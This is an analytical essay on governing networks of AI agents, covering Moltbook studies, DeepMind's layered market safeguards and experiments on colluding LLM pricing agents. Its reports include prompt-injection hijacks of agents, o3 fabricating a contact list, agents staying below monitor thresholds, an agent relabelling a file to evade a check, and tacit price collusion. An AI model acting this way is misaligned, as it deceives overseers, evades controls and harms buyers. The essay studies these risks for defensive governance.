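On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant with a lasting memory. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, according to *OpenClaw, Moltbook, and ClawdLab* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Agents with different owners were meeting in public without assigned roles, so researchers could look for norms forming among them.

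Early results were encouraging. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents for particular words. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action because they contained words such as "run", "should" or "how to". These posts drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did, where a warning was a comment with a phrase like "unsafe" or "don't do this". However, most comments were neutral, and approval was more common than warning. The method is also crude, because it would count a recipe as likely to prompt action, and would count a comment that mentions a risk as a warning even if the comment agreed with the post.

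*MoltNet* (2026) examined the site's topic communities, called submolts. An AI judge found recurring patterns that looked like community norms in 130 of 189 submolts. The paper also examined reactions to a token-trading scheme whose posts had invaded some submolts. Among submolts that discussed the scheme, at least one agent complained about it in 21 of the 30 invaded ones and 30 of the 60 others. These complaints are sanctions in Leibo's sense, but a norm needs a regular pattern of sanctions, and these counts could include submolts with only one complaint.

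In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an agent objects. They compared five submolts with five Reddit communities on similar subjects, using Reddit comments written before language models were widely used. They searched for challenges, such as replies that ask for a source or call a claim wrong, and checked whether the challenged author returned to the discussion.

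| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that receive any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges after which the author returns and properly addresses the problem | 34.4% | 0.4% (4 of 1,005) |

In the philosophy submolt, for example, they found 171 challenges. Two received a reply, and they found no author who had corrected or clarified anything.

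Some of the gap comes from measurement error. Only 22% of the challenges the search found on Moltbook were real, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the difference in reply rates from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. Moltbook's newness does not explain the rest, since a large gap remained when Zhang and colleagues used only the first six months of data from each Reddit community.

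They also tested whether language models can correct themselves. They gave four models a challenge and varied whether each model could see the text of the challenge, was notified of it and could take more than one turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed signs of correcting itself about 41% of the time when it saw the challenge, and about 8% when it did not. A comment on the same topic that contained no challenge had no effect. So the models could often respond to criticism they saw, but Moltbook's agents hardly ever returned to a thread where someone had criticised them. Circulation therefore broke down, and the objections agents wrote rarely led to a correction.

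This weakens the hope that agents will correct one another unprompted, but it doesn't refute the theory, which holds that rebukes work largely by influencing bystanders. An agent might ignore a challenge to its own post and still learn from challenges to others. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites findings that agents shift their content towards whatever attracts upvotes, so approval may influence them. A better test would check whether agents that read a rebuke of someone else later avoid the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied what happened in the thread after a challenge. They also made an exploratory comparison of authors' writing before and after a challenge, which gave weaker signs of a change in behaviour on Reddit.

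### How far people shaped the posts

All of these studies assume that the posts reflect how agents behave, but people had many ways to influence the posts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. The site did not limit registrations, and a researcher showed that one agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that any person with an API key, a credential that lets software use the site, could also post in an agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, investigated several of the screenshots that had made Moltbook famous. Stewart traced some to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that had never existed.

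Even when an agent wrote its own posts, its owner's instructions could determine how sociable it was. One set of rules in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) requires an agent on Moltbook to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent that followed this rule would help lower the return rate in the table, even though a person had chosen that behavior in advance.

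In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, elsiejang1 points out that most of the agents were also copies of Anthropic's Claude running on the same software, so their apparent culture could be one model's habits repeated thousands of times. Leibo's theory predicts that newcomers will come to resemble the group, but copies of one model would resemble each other before they had met. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to place identical newcomers in communities with different norms and check whether they changed in different directions.

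Moltbook also had some central control. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, Schlicht said that a bot called Clawd Clawderberg ran the site and deleted spam. Some of the order on the site may therefore have come from a moderator.

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found statistical patterns familiar from human forums. For example, a few agents did much of the posting, and interest in a post faded with time. But these are patterns of attention, and they could appear on a site with no norms.

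Human interference weakens the favourable findings more than the unfavourable ones. Twenty-one human-written complaints, one in each submolt, would be enough to produce one of the results in *MoltNet*. A few people would find it harder to produce a near-total absence of returning authors across 1,005 challenges, though common settings in the agents' software might cause it. Zhang and colleagues say their results describe one site and how its agents were set up, not language-model agents in general.

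### Norms can be unjust

Slaveholding societies had detailed ideas about appropriate behaviour, and an agent that learned their norms would have helped to run a plantation. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good". They also give less extreme examples. Women are more likely than men to be asked to do necessary work that brings little reward, and to volunteer for it. An authoritarian regime can survive partly because people think it improper to discuss politics, so they never discover how many others dislike the regime.

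One reply is that norms can change, and that a system with many centres of authority gives reformers more places to start. Some communities can try a new norm while others watch the results. Members of a community whose AI tolerates discrimination can leave for another, though Leibo and colleagues admit that leaving may be too hard for people whose friends stay behind.

The quilt paper also answers the charge of relativism, the view that no norm is better than any other. Leibo and colleagues accept that the content of norms varies, but say that people can still study which ways of handling conflict work. They add that pluralistic societies often rely on widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, and can defend those rules on the grounds that they protect coexistence, without claiming they are timeless truths.

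The theory of appropriateness gives grounds to condemn norms that lead to violent conflict. It helps less against stable injustice, because a society can be peaceful when the people it mistreats are too weak to resist. Those people usually have the least power to sanction anyone, so an agent that learns from sanctions will mostly learn the preferences of the strong. The theory needs additions, such as rights that a local majority cannot vote away and a court outside the community to enforce them. Leibo and colleagues leave room for both when they say that communities should customise their AI within broader limits, though someone has to set those limits.

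### Agents have less to lose

Human norms also depend on facts about human life. People feel shame, and they need others for food, work and company. They have one body and usually one name, so a bad reputation follows them. The urge to punish also has a physical side. In a brain-imaging study that Leibo and colleagues cite, a region associated with reward became active when people punished unfairness, even though they gained nothing material. An AI agent may have none of this, and if a forum bans it, its owner can open another account within minutes.

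Leibo and colleagues can reply that their model does not need shame. Alice avoids the apple because she predicts that someone like her would avoid it, and a language model trained on human writing can make the same prediction. They argue that this ability also makes older fears about AI look dated. Researchers once worried that a cleaning robot would throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers unless someone specified the difference, but a language model can already identify the phone as the item that probably has an owner.

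The reply works best for agents that mainly imitate people. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This can teach it to do whatever earns the reward. An agent that breaks into a website to copy an answer may know that people disapprove. In such cases the sanction has to impose a loss on the agent or its owner.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that machines could sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or network connections. An agent that needs these things to do its work depends on others much as people do. This works only if an agent's identity is hard to replace, which it was not on Moltbook. Someone also has to impose the sanctions. Everyone in a community benefits when someone corrects the community's AI, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others.

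In medieval Iceland, which Leibo and colleagues discuss in another context, courts decided who was guilty, but no state officials enforced the verdicts. The victim had the right to collect the fine and could sell that right to someone stronger, so the fines funded enforcement. A similar market could let a small business that an agent had cheated sell its claim to a firm able to pursue the agent's owner. Iceland did have one central official, the law speaker, who memorised the law and had the final word on what it said.

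Leibo and colleagues warn that if agents learn mostly from one another, and people have no way to express disapproval to them, the agents' norms could drift away from human values. The agents might then enforce those norms very effectively by sanctioning one another.

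## Google DeepMind's proposal for safe economies of AI agents

Moltbook's agents could ignore a rebuke because it had no consequences for them, and an owner who lost one account could open another. Two 2025 papers, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposed markets in which every agent would have a registered owner, a lasting record and, for risky work, money it could lose. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described what such markets might look like. Later that year, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a long list of safeguards. Neither paper tests its design on working agents.

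### General ability without a general agent

Tomašev and colleagues propose the safeguards because they think general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, an idea they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their reasoning is mostly economic. The most capable model is expensive to run and most jobs don't need it, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. That demand supports many specialised agents, which makes it profitable to build software that sends each job to the right one. The result would resemble Drexler's collection of services, except that it might form without anyone planning it.

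Google DeepMind's proposal gives the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code to find trends in the figures, and Agent A writes the summary. Each agent lacks a skill or tool that another has, so only the group can produce the report.

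A single strong agent with search and code execution tools could now write that report, so the example explains the mechanism better than it supports the forecast. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues could also point out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, but single agents now often finish tasks that take a day or more. The argument from cost remains stronger, because buyers can still choose a cheap specialist. But it applies mainly to how businesses will buy routine work. The most dangerous abilities may still appear first in the most expensive model, which its developer will run whatever it costs.

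A patchwork would form faster if agents could connect easily. Shared standards help with this, including the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers communicate. A patchwork could also form suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of assigning tasks to existing agents.

People might not notice when it happened. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a network has no release date to prompt such a test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. Some members might even be human, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

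### Planned or accidental, sealed or porous

A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies these economies by their origin and permeability. Origin refers to whether people design the economy on purpose or it emerges as they adopt agents. Permeability is how much the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other.

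Tomašev and colleagues describe the combinations mostly in abstract terms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes present-day systems that nearly match them.

| | Porous | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets an AI agent buy things with a cardholder's permission | GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery or a pasture |
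| **Accidental** | OpenClaw agents that meet on Moltbook and the open web | Assistants of different employees that run into one another in a company's shared calendars and documents |

Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. In GovSim, the agents usually used up the resource quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available, but the fish were simulated. The office assistants are only a loose fit, because they trade nothing and their mistakes affect the company's real work.

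Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental and porous economy unless people act to prevent it. They worry about a repeat of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off American share values. If agents come to book freight and negotiate supplies, a similar collapse could spread well beyond the stock market.

A sealed economy would be useless, so designers have to choose how much exchange with the outside to allow. One option is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Agents could also use this currency to settle conflicts. If two agents try to book the same holiday flat, one can give way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same starting budget, although a more capable agent might still bargain better.

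No single company or government can decide how isolated AI agents will be across the whole economy. A company that isolates its agents may lose business to rivals that don't, so each company has a reason to loosen its restrictions even if all of them would prefer more separation.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any one safeguard to hold. They propose four layers and hope that these will fail for different reasons.

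The proposal starts with the design of the market, which is meant to limit harm that agents cause together even when each looks harmless alone. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would approve actions with effects in the real world. Circuit breakers would respond to sudden spikes in activity, at first by raising fees or slowing down one agent, and in an emergency by pausing all but essential trade. The market would also charge agents for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. It would pay a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant, and a low one for something new that others can verify.

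This layer makes the market less useful. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, and any channel that lets them do so can also let them cause harm there. Human approval may fail when people need it most, because a capable group of agents could send more requests than people can read.

Baseline safety deals with individual agents that are badly built or that someone has hijacked. Each agent would have to pass tests before entering the market and again at intervals. It would also have to resist manipulation, keep a record that auditors can read, and stop its own work and any work it has passed to others when an authorised overseer tells it to. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts to hijack agents by planting instructions in posts on Moltbook within 72 hours.

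These safety tests make careful developers' agents slower and more expensive, and customers who can't see the difference in safety will buy cheaper ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Tomašev and colleagues would counter it with safety certificates that customers are willing to pay extra for, but they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

Monitoring is meant to catch failures that the rules did not anticipate. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes doing this in three stages. AI overseers flag suspicious activity at machine speed, automated adjudicators can freeze an account or a transaction while they gather evidence, and human experts handle the hardest cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds a map of which agents work together, so that overseers can spot a cluster becoming a permanent concentration of capability. It also calls for repeated test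 attacks on the whole market.

Agents that know a threshold may learn to stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact triggers. Hiding them would prevent owners from knowing in advance what will get an account frozen, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether the operator treats everyone alike.

Outside regulation covers problems the market can't or doesn't handle, including harm to people who never joined it and groups of agents that gather enough computing power to crowd out the rest. Courts would assign liability, insurers would charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, and governments could tax dangerous concentrations of computing power. Regulation is slow, though, and disclosure rules can be a heavy burden on small firms. It also requires cooperation between countries, or the worst agents will move to wherever the rules are weakest.

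The hope that the layers will fail for different reasons is the weakest part of the scheme, because several layers rely heavily on AI models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An AI monitor may therefore miss the same fault as the AI judge that approved the work. Ordinary software is more likely to fail in a different way from an AI model. For example, the CaMeL system uses a separate program to control where data can go, so an attacker who fools the language model still can't make it send private files to a forbidden address.

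### Identity, reputation, deposits and liability

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that every agent have an identifier that others cannot forge, and that a central directory link it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Any agents that an agent creates inherit this link. Injured parties could then find someone to hold responsible, and a banned owner couldn't simply return under another name.

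*Virtual Agent Economies* describes identifiers that an agent or its owner controls without a central authority and can take from one platform to another. Reputation would consist of signed credentials. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller has completed a thousand orders, and the seller's agent could show the certificate to buyers elsewhere. A buyer could check the signature but would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

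An agent could easily fake a good reputation by registering several identities and having them praise one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Linking each identity to its owner exposes this. Tomašev and colleagues consider proof of personhood for benefits that each person should receive only once. This could involve scanning an iris or having verified people vouch for a newcomer. Reid and colleagues note that even honest reviews can mislead, because language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising them. They recommend rewarding participants for reporting bad experiences.

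Protecting agents' privacy can conflict with tracking their reputations. Cryptographic proofs could let an agent show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget, so the seller can't raise the price to match. They could also prevent observers from linking an agent's deals to each other. A reputation system needs those links, so its designers would have to decide what to reveal and to whom.

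For risky tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would also require the agent to put a deposit in escrow, an account it cannot touch until the job is over. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or into an insurance pool.

By Krier's reasoning about expected penalties, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in four, the deposit must be more than $4,000. A large company can easily set that aside for each job, but a small one may not be able to. A deposit is easier to collect than a fine because the market already holds the money, even if the agent's owner is abroad or has disappeared. But deposits make the AI overseer worth attacking, because anyone who can fool it may be able to take an honest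 agent's money. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a similar danger with the AI judges that would decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, and want independent bodies to supply and test these judges.

Liability has to cover losses larger than the deposit. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes of harmful behaviour, including a faulty model, a malicious request from a user, hacking by another agent, and misalignment that emerges only when agents interact. In the last case there may be no single party at fault. Both papers propose borrowing from company law, under which a firm is liable for what its employees do together. This is harder to apply to agents, because a firm has a registered address and its own assets, while four agents that met an hour ago to write a financial report may have four owners and no shared property. Until lawmakers decide how to divide such losses,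 injured parties will have to rely mostly on insurance.

### Who runs the market

Somebody has to keep the directory, set the entry tests, choose the hidden triggers and operate the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs some central enforcement. They warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture it and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They respond that the governors must remain "accountable and incorruptible", but say little about how to achieve this. This leaves the proposal relying on the governors' good character, which Madison would not have accepted.

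If one company holds all these powers, authority stays centralised even though trade is distributed. Thousands of agents may choose their own prices and partners, but the company can expel any of them. It would also have commercial reasons to misuse its position. A company that earns a fee on every deal loses money when it halts trading, and one that sells its own agents could set the hidden triggers to favour them. Reid and colleagues set this problem aside by treating a platform's own agents as ordinary participants, even though only the platform writes the rules.

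Parts of the proposal would divide authority. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for several independent bodies that can investigate incidents and intervene, and for licensed private auditors that compete to certify agents. These bodies would restrain the operator only if they could read its records and overrule its decisions, but the paper describes their power over agents more clearly than their power over the operator. Auditors who compete for customers may also be tempted to judge them leniently.

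If portable identifiers let owners take their identities and reputations to a rival market, an operator that treats them badly will lose business. Several such markets, with courts above them, would be a form of polycentric governance. A single market whose operator controls the only directory would be closer to having a single overseer. One party may still need to control the emergency stop, because a crash can spread in seconds, but a different party could decide who enters the market and hear appeals from those it excludes.

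### When no single body governs every agent

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they may agree on among themselves or adopt from a platform. In open environments, unfamiliar agents interact without a common authority.

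| Safeguard | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The organisation gives every agent an account | Members use a shared registry | Nobody can require agents to register |
| Reputation | Hardly needed, since the organisation knows its agents | The platform can tie records to identities | No system in use reliably resists fake identities |
| Emergency stop | The organisation can stop every agent | The platform can slow down or suspend members' agents | Each owner can stop only its own agents |
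| Monitoring | The organisation can log everything | Members can pool their data | Nobody sees the whole population |

People who can control every agent won't necessarily use that control well. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it while people told them it wasn't real. The organisers could have intervened at any time, but they banned o3 only after it had spread made-up information for months.

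The markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose belong in the federated tier, because everyone who enters accepts the operator's rules. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers and then, partway through the negotiations, cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone because the seller is a different company. A marketplace can help by imposing a cooling-off period and settling the dispute.

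An open environment lacks most of these mechanisms. Technical standards for identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents, and people who run agents on their own computers may never apply for any. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult when nobody can reach everyone who might check it. Current systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

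Without a single overseer, there is also no general emergency stop. A stock exchange can halt its own trading, but a fault in a popular tool may spread through many platforms at once, and no operator can stop them all. It is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection for interrupting other people's business. If an agent learned to copy itself and obtain its own computing power, nobody could shut down every copy.

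Agents are also building more of the environment they work in. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found signs of AI authorship in 62% of tools available through the Model Context Protocol in early 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. A market operator can remove a tool that secretly collects data, but a public directory may have nobody responsible for doing so.

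Organisations in an open environment can still protect themselves by treating every unfamiliar agent as hostile, limiting what their own agents can do and capping their spending. They can also adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that have done the same. Let's Encrypt offers a precedent. It gives websites free, automatic certificates that browsers use to set up secure connections, and its service became nearly universal. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body could do something similar for agents, but none has done so.

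A company can enter an open environment without realising it, for example if it builds a service agent for human customers and those customers start sending agents of their own. Outsiders can also trick an agent into using channels its owner doesn't control. The security company Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to add a new chat connection, through which it then answered messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A market that relied on each agent to guard its own connections would be vulnerable to the same trick, so the gateways that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have to block connections that an agent has agreed to.

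## Pricing agents in simulated markets: collusion and published penalties

Google DeepMind's proposed markets would protect buyers partly through competition, since a buyer who distrusts one seller's agent can go to another. That doesn't help if the sellers collude, coordinating at others' expense when they should be competing. People who fix prices often leave evidence of an agreement, such as emails, but pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging a message. Each agent may have a registered owner and a clean record, and be making money exactly as its owner asked.

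### How agents learn to keep prices high

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They had programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how profitable each action tends to be. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but after long training they charged more than firms would under competition. They also seemed to reward and punish one another. When one program cut its price, its rival responded with lower prices that rose back gradually over several rounds, which made undercutting unprofitable.

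Businesses had reasons to avoid such programs, because training was slow and expensive and competitors could exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models, which need no extra training for the task. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention that the rival was also an AI system or explain how sales depended on price.

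If each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's price, both would charge $1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge $1.92. The agents settled above $1.47, and how far above depended on small differences in their instructions. One version prohibited anything that would undermine profitability. Another included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. With the reminder, prices averaged about $1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the prohibition, they were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. Agents given either version already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the reminder seems to have changed how much weight they gave it.

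Newer models behave similarly. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the warning about profitability, the average price was $1.79.

Some of the agents' notes mention avoiding a price war, which suggests one reason. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. Both effects are small, roughly 5% of a monopolist's markup, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

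An owner may struggle to fix the problem by rewording the instructions. Fish and colleagues told some agents that early profit is better than late profit, which should encourage immediate price cuts. Prices stayed about the same, and the agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Asking the model what it would do doesn't help either, since ChatGPT replied that it would not help sellers collude. Several shopkeepers could therefore consult the same model in good faith and all overcharge. They may still be held responsible. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

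Collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profit raised prices by 36%, four raised them by 11%, and five by 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also kept the increase small, but two language models of different sizes still raised prices by 21%.

Replacing one seller can break up a cartel without helping buyers. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), collusion formed in three of five markets and lasted as long as the same two agents stayed. When a new agent took over one firm, the collusion mostly ended, but only because the newcomer set an opening price above the monopoly level.

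### The arithmetic of a cartel

A simple market shows why firms collude and how large a fine has to be to stop them. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and each chooses how much to make. The price is 100 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

A firm that produces q units while its rival produces r units earns q × (90 − q − r). Its profit is highest when q = (90 − r) / 2, and if both firms choose this way, each produces 30 units. If they maximise their joint profit instead, they produce 45 units in total.

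| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| Both keep to a cartel | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 33.75 for the cheat, 22.5 for the other | 43.75 | About 1,139 for the cheat, 759 for the other |

The cartel earns each firm an extra 112.5 a round, or 225 for the two together. Buyers lose much more, as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay falls by 787.5.

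Each firm is tempted to cheat, because making 33.75 units while the other keeps to 22.5 earns it about 127 more in that round. But if the other firm responds by making 30 units in every later round, the cheater loses 112.5 each time. Two such rounds more than cancel the gain, so a cartel can hold together without a contract.

To deter a firm, the expected penalty that Krier described must exceed the gain from colluding. If that gain is 112.5 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine must exceed 450. If the regulator detects only one case in ten, the fine must exceed 1,125, which is more than a cartel member earns in a round. Real cartels can also adjust their prices to the risk. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests penalties based on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a cartel plans its prices over time while facing uncertain detection.

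### A published ladder of penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to design penalties for language-model agents. They put their rules in a governance graph, a public, machine-readable file that lists the standings a firm can have, the permitted moves between them, the penalties, and the ways back to good standing.

| Standing | Consequence | Way back |
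|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Already in good standing |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35% of the round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200 | Compete properly for several rounds, or earn credits that reduce the fine |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | A short period of recovery | Returns to active if no new problem appears |

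The penalties start small and grow, like the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's work on shared resources. Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, apply them. The Oracle uses fixed thresholds to look for suspicious patterns in output and market shares. The Controller changes a firm's standing only in ways the graph permits, and records every change in a log that nobody can edit. Neither overrides a firm's decisions about how much to produce. Before each round, every firm receives a notice with its own standing, its rival's standing and the steps it must take to recover.

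The simulated market had two firms and two products. In a similar earlier experiment, agents divided the market so that each firm took over most sales of the product it could make more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measured how far the firms had divided the products between them. This form of collusion differs from the one in the arithmetic example, where the cartel cuts the output of a single product.

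The experiment compared three conditions: the governance graph, written principles alone, and no rules. The written principles prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. They included a notice that someone might be monitoring, but no penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each run was scored from 0 (no more market division than competition would produce) to 4 (severe collusion).

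| | No rules | Written principles | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average collusion score in all six pairings. Written principles had little effect overall, but when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the principles. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so a mix of developers didn't protect buyers here.

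Publishing the penalties was not enough to prevent misconduct. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The arithmetic example suggests why the fines need to escalate. A 35% fine would cost a cartel member about 354, which is too little to deter it at a 25% chance of detection, but a 75% fine would cost it about 759.

The improvement in the scores may overstate the benefit to buyers. The Oracle looked for concentration and specialisation, which the collusion score also measured, and firms received notices advising them to diversify. A firm could improve its score by diversifying while still limiting its total output to keep prices up. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines themselves. The experiment also introduced the fines and the personalised notices together, so we can't separate their effects.

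Fines were much less effective in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model acting as a warden fined firms in a price-setting market, with only a minor effect on collusion. This may be because the fines were usually a few per cent of profit, compared with at least 35% under the governance graph. The two experiments also used different kinds of market and different enforcers.

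### When a written rule is enough

Written rules without penalties worked much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An AI agent had to find a specialist to work on a confidential file. A specialist at another organisation offered the best result, but the agent could not send the file there without approval or an authorised way of removing the sensitive material. Abdullah X ran 384 trials with each set of rules.

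| Arrangement | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

With the detailed rule, agents never tried to send the file improperly. With software that checked the original permission, they tried in 51 trials, and the software stopped them every time. In 44 of those trials, the agent then finished the job in a permitted way. Such software depends on the reliability of the records it checks, and the version that checked the current label failed because an agent could relabel the file and then send it.

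The detailed rule probably worked here because it was easy to follow. Sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise, and the rule explicitly covered relabelled or summarised versions of the file. The agent also gave up little by obeying, since asking for approval earned it 9 out of a possible 10 points. To obey a rule against collusion, a firm in a cartel has to give up extra profit in every round, and no single production decision is obviously a violation. Only one agent made decisions in the file task, so the task provides no evidence about collusion.

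### Whether rules can replace good dispositions

Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules that lead self-interested people to produce good results for everyone. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules cannot fully replace concern for others, because no contract covers everything that might matter.

For example, suppose a contract fines a carrier for late deliveries regardless of road conditions. The carrier should normally hurry, but in a flood it should wait, because hurrying would endanger other people. A selfish carrier hurries in both cases because the fine is the same. Raising or lowering the fine can't solve this, since any fine that suits one case is wrong for the other.

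Huang and colleagues make this argument mathematically. They group situations that the rules cannot distinguish and look for groups in which no single course of action is best in every situation. They then compare the highest total welfare the agents could achieve with the highest that self-interested agents would achieve in equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own actions. The theorem states that self-interested agents achieve less than the maximum, on average, under every available set of rules.

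This conclusion depends heavily on Huang and colleagues' assumption that, whatever the rules, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. This assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if the designer can offer unlimited rewards for the right outcome. It is realistic for most contracts, but the theorem gives little indication of how large the loss will be in any particular market.

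Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, which give weight to other agents' welfare. Such an agent maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of all the agents,

where λ is zero for a selfish agent and larger for a more prosocial one. If λ is large enough, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium. In their simulations, groups of prosocial agents sharing a resource earned more and used it up less often than selfish ones, with every kind of contract and every model they tried.

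However, agents that care about one another may harm everyone else. In the two-firm market, a seller that cares about its rival's profit will produce less. With λ = 1, each firm produces about 25.7 units instead of 30, and as λ grows, their output approaches the cartel's 22.5. Prosocial sellers would help buyers only if the total they care about included buyers' welfare. Similarly, an auditor should care more about the public than about the company it audits.

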